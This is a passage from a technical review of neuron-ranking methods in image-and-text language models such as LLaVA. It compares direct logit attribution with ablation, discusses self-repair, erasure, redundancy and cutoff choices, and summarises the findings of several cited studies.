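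The effect is also less clear for narrower groups. When Zhao and colleagues applied ConAct to six language groups within India, accuracy on a group's own questions changed by −3 to +4 points. Each group had only 100 to 143 test questions, so a single answer shifts accuracy by up to one point, and these changes may well be due to chance.

The same design would work for objects. One could select neurons for "dog" on one set of pictures, zero them on a second set, and compare the logit of "dog" in the second set with the logits of "cat" and "horse" in pictures of those animals.

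### Five neurons that disable the whole model

Without such a comparison, an ablation result can be badly misleading. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Minimal neuron ablation triggers catastrophic collapse in the language core*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes an image-and-text model fail completely. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP to describe pictures from ten categories, including dogs, cars and cups. For each neuron, they computed

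$$I = \operatorname{mean}\left(\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial a}\right|^{\alpha}|a|\right),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the model's loss and the mean is over pictures. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, adding more until the model collapsed.

Removing five neurons from LLaVA-1.5, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30, was enough to raise its perplexity on pictures of dogs from 2.2 to about 8,800, and the model no longer produced a meaningful description. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a value of 1 would be perfect. Removing five random neurons had a negligible effect.

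Disabling the top five neurons from a ranking on pictures of dogs stops the caption from mentioning a dog, while disabling five random neurons makes no difference. For "dog", this result meets the same standard as Pan and colleagues' test. But Lu and colleagues found the same five neurons for all ten categories. These neurons are essential for producing any text, so a zero-ablation ranking for "dog", "car" or "cup" could place them near the top every time.

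The formula helps explain why the sets are identical. Lu and colleagues used $\alpha = 0$ for LLaVA, which removes the gradient and ranks neurons only by the size of their activations. They used $\alpha = 1$ for InstructBLIP, where collapse took between 1,200 neurons for cars and 10,600 for trains. They interpret the difference as greater robustness in InstructBLIP, but they ranked neurons differently in the two models, so the choice of $\alpha$ may explain some of it.

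Their headline figure is four neurons rather than five, but these "neurons" are entries in the output vector of a feed-forward layer, which has 4,096 entries in this model. Each entry is a sum over all 11,008 hidden neurons in the layer, so setting an entry to zero is a different intervention from removing one of those neurons.

On pictures of cars, removing the first four neurons made the captions match the pictures less well but left perplexity roughly stable. Removing the fifth as well made perplexity jump. Scoring neurons one at a time could miss such a combined effect, and scoring them by the change at each step would attribute most of the effect to the fifth neuron.

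In LLaVA's image encoder, by contrast, Lu and colleagues had to remove 17% to 30% of the neurons before the descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and even then perplexity rose only to between about 3 and 9. Measuring perplexity can thus distinguish a model that no longer recognizes what is in the picture from one that can no longer write coherently. Recording the logits of unrelated words would serve the same purpose when ranking single neurons.

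Lu and colleagues tested only zero ablation. If the five neurons have similar activations on every picture, as the identical lists suggest, mean ablation would change very little, because it replaces each neuron's activation with its average. The model might then not collapse, and the neurons would rank high for "dog" under zero ablation but low under mean ablation.

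## Why the two kinds of score rank neurons differently

For a neuron in the last layer, direct logit attribution and zero ablation give the same score if the final normalization keeps its original scale. No later unit can respond to the change, so setting the activation $a_i$ to zero removes only $a_i w_i$ from the final residual stream, and the token's logit falls by exactly the normalized DLA score. Zeroing the neuron at every position has the same effect on the prediction as zeroing it only at the last position, because a last-layer neuron's output at other positions can't reach the prediction.

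If ablation replaces a last-layer neuron's activation $a_i$ with $\tilde a$ instead of zero, the logit falls by $(a_i-\tilde a)/a_i$ times the neuron's DLA score. A last-layer neuron that is about equally active on every picture therefore scores near zero under mean ablation, however high DLA ranks it. In earlier layers, the two scores can differ even under zero ablation, because removing the neuron changes the input to later units.

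### Direct, indirect and total effects

McGrath and colleagues borrow three definitions from causal inference. A neuron's *total effect*, which ablation measures, is the change in the output when researchers replace the neuron's activation and let every later unit respond. The *direct effect* is the change when they replace the activation but hold every later unit at its value from the unmodified run, so that only the neuron's direct contribution to the output changes. The *indirect effect* is the change when they leave that direct contribution in place but give every later unit its value from the ablated run.

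As long as the normalization scale stays fixed, the logit is a sum of contributions, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. For zero ablation of neuron $i$,

$$T_i = c_i + \sum_{j\ \text{later}}\big(c_j-c'_j\big).$$

Here $c_i$ is the DLA score of neuron $i$, $c_j$ is the score of a later neuron or attention layer in the normal run, and $c'_j$ is that unit's score after neuron $i$ is ablated. Any drop in a later unit's score for the word after the ablation adds to neuron $i$'s total effect, and any rise subtracts from it.

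In the following invented example, the sum over later units reverses the whole ranking.

| Neuron | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect | Rank by DLA | Rank by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in a late layer | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| B, in the last layer | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| C, in a middle layer | 0.4 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 3 | 2 |
| D, in an early layer | 0.05 | +1.8 | 1.85 | 4 | 1 |

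Neuron A directly adds a lot to the "dog" logit, but when a researcher ablates it, later units restore 1.5 of the 2.0 that the logit loses. Neuron D adds almost nothing directly, but it raises the contributions of three later neurons by 0.6 each, and ablating it removes those increases. The top two neurons are therefore A and B by direct logit attribution, but D and C by ablation.

### Second-order effects in CLIP

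The main multimodal evidence on indirect effects comes from CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA uses. CLIP compares the encoder's output vector with vectors for texts such as "A photo of a dog", so the counterpart of a DLA score is a neuron's direct contribution to that output vector. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that the direct contribution from the feed-forward layers is nearly constant across images. Ranking neurons by direct effect would therefore do little to identify the ones that matter for dogs.

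They instead follow each neuron's writing through one later attention layer and from there to the output. With $a^p$ for the neuron's activation at patch $p$, $\alpha^p_{\ell',h}$ for the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell'$ pays to that patch, $V_{\ell',h}$ for the matrix the head applies to what it reads, and $P$ for the encoder's output projection, the second-order effect is

$$\phi = \sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_h\sum_p a^p\,\alpha^p_{\ell',h}\;\big(P\,V_{\ell',h}\,w\big).$$

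The part in brackets is the same for every image, much like a neuron's projection on a token in DLA.

Gandelsman's group tested the measure on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, using a 12-layer version of CLIP. They took all the neurons of layer 9 and replaced their second-order effects with averages over about 5,000 images. Accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the activations themselves with averages, so that later layers could respond, accuracy was 52.3%. (They call this second measurement the "indirect effect", but it covers a neuron's overall contribution and is a total effect in the terms used here.)

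Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to self-repair. That is plausible, but the gap of almost 23 points doesn't measure self-repair alone. Replacing the activations also changes where the heads attend, and it changes routes that the second-order effect leaves out, such as those through later feed-forward layers or through two attention layers in turn. The gap is the net result of these changes and any self-repair. The experiment also removed a whole layer's neurons at once, so it doesn't rank individual neurons.

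Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, so averaging over images can also make the rankings disagree. If a neuron contributes 1.0 on 2% of images and nothing on the rest, its average is 0.02. A neuron that contributes 0.05 to every image has a higher average, even though the first neuron's effect is twenty times as large on the images where it contributes.

The same calculation would work in LLaVA's language model, with the unembedding row for "dog" in place of CLIP's output projection. It would score neurons at the image patches, which have no direct effect on the next word, without ablating them.

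### Self-repair in text-only models

McGrath and colleagues scored every attention layer and every feed-forward layer of a text-only model on 1,209 factual prompts, once by DLA and once by resample ablation with values from 15 other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the DLA score was larger. One would expect the reverse, since ablating a unit removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt the units that depend on it. The two scores also correlated poorly, except in late layers.

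McGrath's group found the reason by recomputing every layer's DLA score after each ablation. In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the same answer's logit, while late feed-forward layers that had been lowering that logit lowered it less. The group named the first response the Hydra effect and found that the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. The compensation there was also quite regular. At attention layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers compensated.

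Repair by later layers can change a ranking only when the restored share differs between neurons. If later layers restored 70% of every neuron's contribution, all total effects would be 30% of the direct ones and the order would stay the same. Depth alone guarantees some difference, because the last layers have little or nothing after them. A middle-layer neuron with a direct effect of 1.5 and 70% repair has a total effect of 0.45, so it ranks below a last-layer neuron with a direct effect of 0.6 and no repair. This can affect rankings that pool all layers, such as the one by Pan and colleagues.

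Repair also varies a great deal within layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports ablations of single attention heads in several text-only models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. It defines self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output. If a head's direct effect on the right token is 0.5 and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied by head and token. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how ablation changed that token's logit. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

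That makes any ranking based on a single caption less reliable. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error seldom moves an important one into the unimportant group. Their argument is reasonable when deciding whether a neuron belongs on a list at all, but much weaker for the order of the list or for neurons near the cutoff.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalization, which enlarges the remaining logits when removing a component shrinks the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a small model and examined the tokens where it had its largest direct effects. The stream shrank on about 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They estimate that, across many layers, normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call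 this figure directional because the ratio is so erratic that they had to cap it between 0 and 100% on each token.

Individual neurons also contributed to the repair. When the researchers ablated a head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the final layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. These neurons had often been lowering the logit of the token the head promoted, and they lowered it less once the head was ablated. The neurons involved varied between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A top-k list ranked by DLA omits these opposing neurons, even though they partly explain why the neurons at the top have low ablation scores.

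It is unclear why a network would repair damage that it never suffers in use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may correct whatever error remains in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. Under this hypothesis, if an early head doesn't correct an error, a later head that can correct it does so.

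### Writing that later layers erase

In the invented example, neuron A has a direct effect of 2.0 and a total effect of 0.5. Two different mechanisms could explain these numbers. Later units may cancel most of what A writes in the normal run, or they may compensate for its loss only when A is ablated.

| Mechanism | A's push | Later units, normal run | Net, normal run | Later units, A ablated | Net, A ablated |
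|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |

Ablating A lowers the "dog" logit by 0.5 in both rows. With erasure, A's net contribution to the logit is only 0.5, so DLA overstates its importance. With backup, A contributes the full 2.0 in the normal run, so ablation understates its importance.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) documents a clear case of erasure in a four-layer text-only model. The output of one attention head in the first layer stayed almost unchanged in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of it. To check that these heads were reacting to the early head, the researchers hid its output from them, and the share left in the stream after the third layer's attention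 rose from 12% to 91%.

DLA bases the early head's score on everything the head wrote, including what other heads later erase, and counts the erasure in the erasing heads' scores. Across 30 text samples, the early head's contributions and the erasing heads' contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average.

The team then built prompts to exploit the weakness. For "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist", the model's most likely next token is "Church", and the early head has a high DLA score for it. When the team fed that head unrelated text instead, its score for "Church" stayed about the same across 300 random replacements, so the score did not depend on what the sentence was about. Four other heads with high DLA scores lost much of their score under the same treatment, as expected of heads that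 use the context.

Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over varied prompts and adding activation patching, and note that they studied only one head in one small model. Their replacement test carries over easily to captions, though. A researcher can keep the text "a large, fluffy white" and replace the picture of the dog with one of a bridge. If a neuron's DLA score for "dog" stays high after the swap, the neuron isn't responding to the dog in the picture, but it may be responding to the words already in the caption.

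### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in their October 2026 preprint, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that much apparent self-repair is opposition that was there before the ablation. They asked four text-only models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict, which they measured as the logit difference between "true" and "false" tokens.

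Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied the signal in steps. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on the partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a-a').$$

At $\lambda=1$ the neuron has its normal activation, at $\lambda=0$ it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at $\lambda=-1$ it has the partner's activation. At each step, they patched a later unit with its own value from the partner statement and recorded how much of the verdict disappeared. This gives the later unit's contribution $E_r$. Between $-1$ and $1$, the contributions lay close to straight lines:

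$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

Units with a positive slope are *relays*, which pass on the core's signal, and units with a negative slope are *counterweights*, whose contribution rises as the signal weakens. One counterweight in Gemma, neuron 7088 of layer 38, contributed −1.42 to the verdict on true statements in the normal run and +0.47 after the core neurons took their partner values. The straight line indicates that this neuron responds in proportion at every step, although these two values alone could also come from a backup that switches on.

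Of 81 later directions (each a neuron, an output channel of an attention head or a combination of weights), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A nonzero slope doesn't prove that the response is linear, so the researchers also fitted a line to each direction's response at three settings and used it to predict the response at two settings in between. The median error was 9% of a direction's range of response, so the response is smooth and nearly linear, although other smooth curves could fit as well. The ratio of counterweights to relays probably doesn't generalize, because the researchers chose only directions whose write vectors favour or suppress words about truth and falsity.

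If later units respond in proportion to the signal removed, they can offset a small loss as well as a large one. The self-repair seen for whole layers and attention heads would then be more likely to apply to single neurons too, which produce much smaller changes.

The preprint also gives a reason to distrust comparisons between neurons under zero ablation. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4 on the dog and 0 on a goat. Setting it to zero puts it at $\lambda=-1$, the goat value. If another neuron has activations of 5 and 3, setting it to zero puts it at $\lambda=-4$, far beyond what changing the animal would produce. The ranking then compares interventions of unequal strength, and the later units' responses are unequal too. Mean ablation can also be too strong, and in the preprint's data it reached a strength of 5.1 for some statements.

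Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the change they audited to normalization, whereas Rushing and Nanda estimated about 30%, but the two figures measure different things. The 4.5% is a share of the change in three later neurons' contributions, one in each of three models, with 50 pairs of statements per model, and it comes from the most extreme setting they tried. The 30% is a share of an attention head's direct effect on ordinary text. Also, swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas removing a component usually does.

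The output measure matters as well. If normalization enlarges every logit by 2%, it adds 0.40 to a logit of 20 but only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3. Normalization is therefore less likely to distort a ranking based on neurons' effect on "dog" minus "goat" than one based on their effect on the plain logit.

It is unclear how far counterweights explain self-repair elsewhere. The evidence comes from text-only models giving a one-word verdict, apart from one additional test on attention heads in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law. Ahmad's group also says that nothing rules out units that have no influence in the normal run and act only after an ablation.

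### Redundant neurons

Redundancy makes ablation scores small even when later layers don't react to the ablation. If either of two neurons is enough to raise the logit of "dog" by 1, each scores 0 when ablated alone, although ablating both lowers the logit by 1. If the model needs both neurons to raise the logit, each scores 1, and the two scores add up to twice the effect of ablating both.

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 to name the main object in a photograph with a single word and blocked the flow of image information through one attention head at a time. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. They then blocked many heads at once, in many combinations, and fitted a linear model that uses which heads were intact to predict the logit.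 Each head's score is its coefficient in this model.

In the two-neuron example, the regression gives both neurons 0.5 whether the model needs one of them or both, because it averages over runs with and without the other neuron. For heads, the linear model worked well, and its predictions had a correlation above 0.88 with the measured logits in all ten image-and-text models that Kim and colleagues tested. Removing the answer took many more heads than restoring it, as expected when several heads can do the same job. This difference grew with the size of the model.

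The method would be hard to apply to all 352,256 neurons of the 7B LLaVA-1.5, because estimating that many regression coefficients takes a great many runs. It would be feasible for a shortlist of a few hundred neurons.

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) report a small example from LLaVA-1.5 in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*. They trained a classifier to predict from layer 31 whether the model's answer would be correct, then took the five neurons the classifier relied on most. Ablating any one of them left accuracy on 200 questions at 54.5%. Ablating all five lowered it to 52.5%, and accuracy on object-identification questions fell from 100% to 91.7%. Ablating five random neurons made no difference.

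Layer 31 is the last layer, so self-repair by later units can't explain why ablating single neurons had no effect on accuracy. The simpler explanation is that accuracy changes only when another answer overtakes the right one, and ablating five neurons together may shift the logits enough for that to happen when ablating one doesn't. The logits might well have shown an effect for each neuron.

The evidence is weak in any case, because a drop of two points is only four answers out of 200. Mann and colleagues also report that ablating the same five neurons in any of six layers, including layer 31, changed accuracy by less than 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the two-point drop. For the other two models in the study, they take the total number of neurons to be the width of the residual stream, so those "neurons" are entries in a layer's output, not hidden units. The same may be true of the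 five in LLaVA.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested whether compensation follows any disturbance of a certain size. In an image model without a language component, it compared the removal of blocks of layers with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the blocks computed. The compensation depended on the content of the removed block, not on the size of the change.

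### How closely the rankings agree in practice

No published study seems to have correlated DLA and ablation scores neuron by neuron in a multimodal language model, so the size of the disagreement for "dog" in LLaVA is unknown. Results for other components are mixed.

McGrath and colleagues measured their low correlations on whole layers, but *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found strong agreement between DLA and ablation for individual attention heads in text-only language models, at least on the reasoning questions it tested. Whether the two scores disagree probably depends on how much of the computation happens in late components, which have few components after them to compensate for an ablation or erase their output.

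The nearest multimodal comparison is in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It compared activation patching with attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of the same effect. For the model π0.5, the rank correlation between the two was 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect for one type of input change, but activation patching gave a negative effect for that type. Excluding it raised the rank correlation to 0.25, which was still not statistically significant.

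Neither of these scores is DLA, so the result doesn't show how direct and total effects compare. But it matters for studies that compare them using attribution patching, the obvious shortcut to ablating every neuron. If attribution patching can be this inaccurate, a low correlation between DLA and estimated total effects could come from errors in the estimates. A convincing study would have to ablate a sample of neurons from every layer, including neurons with high and low DLA scores.

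### What a disagreement indicates about a neuron

When DLA ranks a neuron high and ablation ranks it low, the most informative step is to compare the later units' DLA scores before and after the ablation. If negative scores shrink toward zero, later units were cancelling the neuron's contribution, and calling it an important "dog" neuron overstates its role. If positive scores grow, the neuron does help to produce the word in the normal run, but later units compensate when it is ablated. If hardly any unit's output changes, the cause is more likely to be the normalization or a replacement value close to the neuron's usual activation. A second run with a fixed normalization scale can confirm whether the normalization is responsible.

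A neuron that scores low on DLA and high on ablation mostly works through other units. The differences $c_j-c'_j$ show which later neurons or attention layers contribute less to the "dog" logit when the neuron is ablated, and they are better evidence of its role than the tokens its write vector favours. The neuron may also have little to do with dogs. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, removing five neurons made LLaVA-1.5 incoherent. Those neurons would strongly affect the logit of almost any word, so the logits of unrelated words need checking too.

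The two scores can also have opposite signs. Removing a neuron that writes toward "dog" can raise the word's logit, even with the normalization scale fixed, if the neuron's effect through later units lowers the logit by more than its direct contribution raises it. Removing a neuron that writes against "dog" can lower the logit if units that favour the word depend on its output. In both cases, a list of the tokens the neuron favours would suggest the opposite of its total effect on "dog".

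A neuron can be involved in processing a concept even if it scores low on both measures. For example, an early neuron that detects fur at the image patches has no direct effect on the next word, and if ten others detect the same fur, ablating that neuron alone changes nothing. Only ablating the whole group would reveal its role.

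## Choosing how many top neurons to keep

Each of these methods scores every neuron, and researchers then have to decide how many of the top-scoring neurons to keep. They usually pick a round number, and often use several different ones in the same paper.

### Cutoffs in published work

Pan and colleagues keep between one and 1,000 neurons, depending on the purpose. They don't explain these numbers, except to say that they chose five "empirically" for editing most images.

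For their image contrast, Wang and colleagues pool the top 100 neurons from each picture of a concept and keep the highest-scoring fifth. They use smaller subsets for some tests.

| Study and purpose | Neurons kept | Share of the model's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, specificity | 1 | 0.0002% |
| Pan and colleagues, noise and editing | 5 | 0.0009% |
| Pan and colleagues, word meanings | 10 | 0.002% |
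| Pan and colleagues, overlap between pictures | mainly 100 | 0.02% |
| Pan and colleagues, heat maps | 1 to 1,000 | up to 0.18% |
| Wang and colleagues, main set | 601 on average | 0.17% |
| Wang and colleagues, word meanings | about 30 | 0.009% |
| Wang and colleagues, distribution over layers | 500 | 0.14% |

The shares in the table are for the 13B LLaVA in the first study and LLaVA-NeXT in the second. In Janus-Pro, Wang and colleagues' main set averages 847 neurons, a share of 0.26%.

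The figure of 601 depends partly on how many pictures Wang and colleagues used, because it is a fifth of a pool of about 3,000 neurons drawn from the top 100 for each picture. With a single picture, the pool would contain 100 neurons and the final set 20. They estimate their computing time for 200 pictures per concept. If they used that many throughout, the top-100 lists had 20,000 places in total, and each neuron in the pool filled about seven of them on average. More pictures would add more neurons that rarely make the top 100, and the final set would grow with the pool.

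In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) score neurons in image classifiers for concepts such as "mammal". They write that the scores can't show exactly how many neurons are responsible for a concept. They suggest setting a threshold, since a score near zero means that a neuron is irrelevant, but in their own experiments they mostly keep the top 10 or 20.

### Near-ties at the cutoff

Suppose the seven highest-scoring neurons for "dog" have true scores of 3.50, 2.10, 1.40, 1.20, 1.15, 1.14 and 1.12, and all other neurons score far lower. Each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.1. Direct logit attribution gives the same score every time for the same picture and text, so this error represents how much scores vary across dog pictures and prompts.

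The difference between two measured scores then has a standard error of $0.1\times\sqrt2\approx0.14$. If the true scores of two neurons differ by $d$, the neurons swap places with probability

$$P(\text{swap})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{0.14}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. The fifth and sixth neurons differ by 0.01, so they swap about 47% of the time, and which of them makes the top five is close to a coin toss. The first and second differ by 1.4, about ten standard errors, so they almost never swap.

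The measured top five contains the right five neurons in only about 27% of repetitions. The measured top three contains the right three in about 87%, because its cutoff falls in the wider gap between 1.4 and 1.20. A shorter list can therefore be more stable than a longer one if it ends at a wider gap.

With a hundred times as many pictures, the standard error would drop to 0.01, but the fifth and sixth neurons would still swap 24% of the time. Getting this below 5% would take about 540 times the original number of pictures. Near-ties matter less for the content of long lists. A list of a thousand probably has many more neurons close to its cutoff, but each swap replaces only 0.1% of the list, compared with 20% of a top five.

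Near-ties also occur in real rankings. For "grass" in LLaVA's caption of the red motorcycle, Pan and colleagues report scores of 1.150 for the fourth neuron and 1.145 for the fifth. The fourth, L20.U7408, favours "grass" and "garden", while the fifth, L29.U7377, favours "gr" and "Grant". On a slightly different photograph, L29.U7377 might replace L20.U7408 in a top-four list, and the list would look less related to grass.

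Pan and colleagues also list LLaVA's top four neurons for 24 nouns before and after shuffling the image patches. The neuron originally ranked first stayed in the top four for all 24 nouns, the second and third each dropped out for two, and the fourth dropped out for four. Three of the four neurons for "doorway" dropped out, but the word also followed different text in the new caption, so the shuffling wasn't the only change. These are only a few published examples, but they fit the expectation that neurons ranked near the cutoff are the most likely to drop out.

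### Results that change with the cutoff

Wang, Lee and Qi tested how well their top units locate objects. They took the top 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the units in one layer of a classifier, trained a small linear detector for "animal" on them, and used the detector to draw a box around the bird in each photograph. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. The table gives the share of photographs with a correct box.

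| Units kept | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.6% | 60.2% | 49.0% |
| 20% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 55.8% |
| 40% | 61.3% | 77.3% | 52.8% |
| 80% | 64.8% | 80.2% | 56.2% |

With 10% of the units, VGG16 does better than ResNet50 by about six points, but with 40% it does worse by 16. Wang, Lee and Qi conclude that few units in VGG16 and most units in ResNet50 contribute to recognizing animals. Another possibility is that VGG16's units carry much the same information, so almost any 10% would be enough. Random sets of each size would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include them. In a related network, VGG19, the top 20 units did better than 20 random ones. The detector also shows only what information the units contain, and the classifier may not use all of it.

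The better of two ranking methods can also become the worse one as more neurons are kept. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found this in M-BERT, a text-only model. They ranked neurons for grammatical attributes such as gender, number and tense, using "neuron" to mean one of the 768 entries of a word's vector, not a feed-forward unit. One ranking came from the weights of a linear classifier. The other came from a classifier that assumes each entry follows a bell curve and adds entries one at a time, each time choosing the one that helps it most.

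Antverg and Belinkov then trained the linear classifier on the top $k$ neurons from each ranking. It was more accurate with the other classifier's ranking when $k$ was small, but with its own when $k$ was larger. They suggest that the one-at-a-time method finds a few very informative neurons and misses many of the rest. This is a reason for caution about comparisons at a single cutoff in multimodal models. Pan and colleagues compared DLA with the other two scores on word meanings only at ten neurons, so the order of the three scores could be different at a thousand.

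Pan and colleagues' S@m has a similar problem. It is the top neurons' average contribution score over $m$ related or random tokens. The table gives the averages for related tokens.

| Model | S@1 | S@5 | S@10 | S@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 3.549 | 2.920 | 2.333 | 0.467 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.504 | 2.133 | 1.774 | 0.355 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 1.949 | 1.637 | 1.295 | 0.259 |

In all three models, S@50 is one fifth of S@10 to within rounding. For LLaVA, multiplying the averages by the number of tokens gives a total score of 23.33 for the first ten tokens and 23.35 for all fifty. This is odd because the sixth to tenth tokens add about 1.7 each, but the next forty add almost nothing in total.

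This pattern would appear if only ten of the fifty concepts had non-zero scores. That is unlikely, because a neuron's eleventh most favoured token should score only slightly less than its tenth. The averages for random tokens also fit a fivefold drop, even though those tokens aren't ranked by score. Pan and colleagues don't explain the drop, and its cause is unclear. The related tokens still score more than a hundred times as high as the random ones at every $m$, so the comparison between the two groups still holds. But 0.467 is probably not the true average over fifty related concepts, and it shouldn't serve as evidence that a neuron's effect fades beyond its first ten tokens.

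Heat maps can look much the same at very different cutoffs. Pan and colleagues write that in examples with 1 to 1,000 neurons, the highlighted areas match the concept throughout. Suppose a picture contains a dog, and 100 neurons have activations 2 units higher on the dog than elsewhere, while another 900 have no preference. The average over all 1,000 is 0.2 higher on the dog, so the dog can be the brightest part of the map although 90% of the neurons are unrelated to it. Pan and colleagues also produce masks that show the brightest 5% of each map, and these cover the same share of the picture however weak the contrast is. A convincing heat map for the top 1,000 neurons doesn't show that the thousandth is related to the concept.

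### When "k" counts something else

Claims that a result doesn't depend on $k$ need checking, since $k$ isn't always a number of neurons. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes its method's performance on the image classifiers ResNet50 and GoogLeNet as relatively insensitive to $k$, but there $k$ is the number of image patches that define what a unit responds to, 50 by default. A separate number, $\tau$, limits how many units the method selects from the preceding layer as the main influences on a given unit. The default for $\tau$ is 16, but a layer can have more selected units than that because the method selects separately for each unit in the layer above.

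Cao and colleagues tried $\tau$ values of 4, 8 and 16, measuring accuracy after disabling the selected units and again after disabling all the others. When only the selected units remained, smaller values of $\tau$ made performance less stable and reduced accuracy more. In ResNet50, adding 50% more units to the sets for $\tau=16$ had little or no effect. This suggests that 16 was enough for that classifier to recognize the classes they tested, but it is weak evidence about how many neurons a captioning model needs for "dog".

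They also removed random groups of 1 to 50 units and compared the effect on a later unit with the sum of the removed units' scores. For single units, the correlation was always above 0.6, and in several layers of ResNet50 it was almost perfect, but it fell as the groups grew. A ranking of individual neurons may therefore predict the effect of removing the top five better than the effect of removing the top thousand.

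### Rules that set the number

A rule can replace the fixed number. In the formulas below, $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ are the scores of all $N$ neurons in descending order, and $k$ is the number of neurons the rule keeps.

The simplest rule keeps a fixed fraction $p$ of the model's $N$ neurons, so $k=pN$. $k$ then scales with the size of the model, but it is the same for every concept. Even a small percentage can be a large number of neurons. The 1% that Zhao and colleagues removed from Qwen2.5-VL was about 5,300 neurons, more than a thousand times as many as a top-five cutoff selects.

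With a score threshold $t$, researchers keep every neuron for which $s_i\ge t$, so the number can vary between concepts. In Pan and colleagues' scores for LLaVA's caption of the miniature figurine, a threshold of 0.5 would keep at least five neurons each for "figurine", "toy" and "model", two each for "surface" and "area", and none for "table". The top five neurons for "table" score between 0.32 and 0.46, and presumably some neurons did contribute to the word. Raw DLA scores also depend on the size of the residual stream, so the same threshold can be strict for one picture and lenient for another.

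A threshold relative to the top score, $s_i\ge r\,s_{(1)}$, does not depend on the scale of the scores. With $r=0.5$, it keeps one neuron for "surface", whose top two scores are 3.676 and 0.620, and at least five for "table". But one very high score can exclude other neurons that have a sizeable effect.

Another rule keeps enough neurons to account for a share $q$ of the total positive score:

$$k=\min\Big\{n:\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}s_{(i)}\ \ge\ q\sum_{s_i>0}s_i\Big\}.$$

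Hundreds of thousands of tiny scores can dominate the total, even though this rule sounds like a natural way to explain half of a word's logit. Suppose that the seven invented "dog" neurons above are part of the 7B LLaVA-1.5 and that another 176,000 neurons each have a score of 0.001. The seven scores add up to 11.6 and the others to 176, so the rule would have to keep more than 82,000 neurons to reach half of the total. Leaving the scores uncentred can make this worse. The rule also ignores neurons with negative scores, so half of the positive total can be more than the word's whole logit.

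A researcher can also look for a natural break and end the list at the largest gap:

$$k=\arg\max_n\,\big(s_{(n)}-s_{(n+1)}\big).$$

For "surface", this gives one neuron, which seems reasonable. For "table", the largest gap within the published top five is only 0.06, between the second and third neurons, and there is no reason to treat it as a meaningful cutoff. The rule also tends to produce very short lists. If the scores are random draws from a distribution with an exponential tail, the average gap after the $n$th score is proportional to $1/n$, so the widest gaps tend to come near the top even though nothing separates the neurons into groups.

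### Comparing scores with chance

A null distribution shows what scores a neuron gets when the concept is absent. To build one, a researcher could keep the caption text, swap in $B$ pictures that contain no dog, and compute each neuron's score for "dog" again. If $s_i$ is the neuron's score on the dog and $s_i^{(b)}$ its score on replacement picture $b$, then its p-value is

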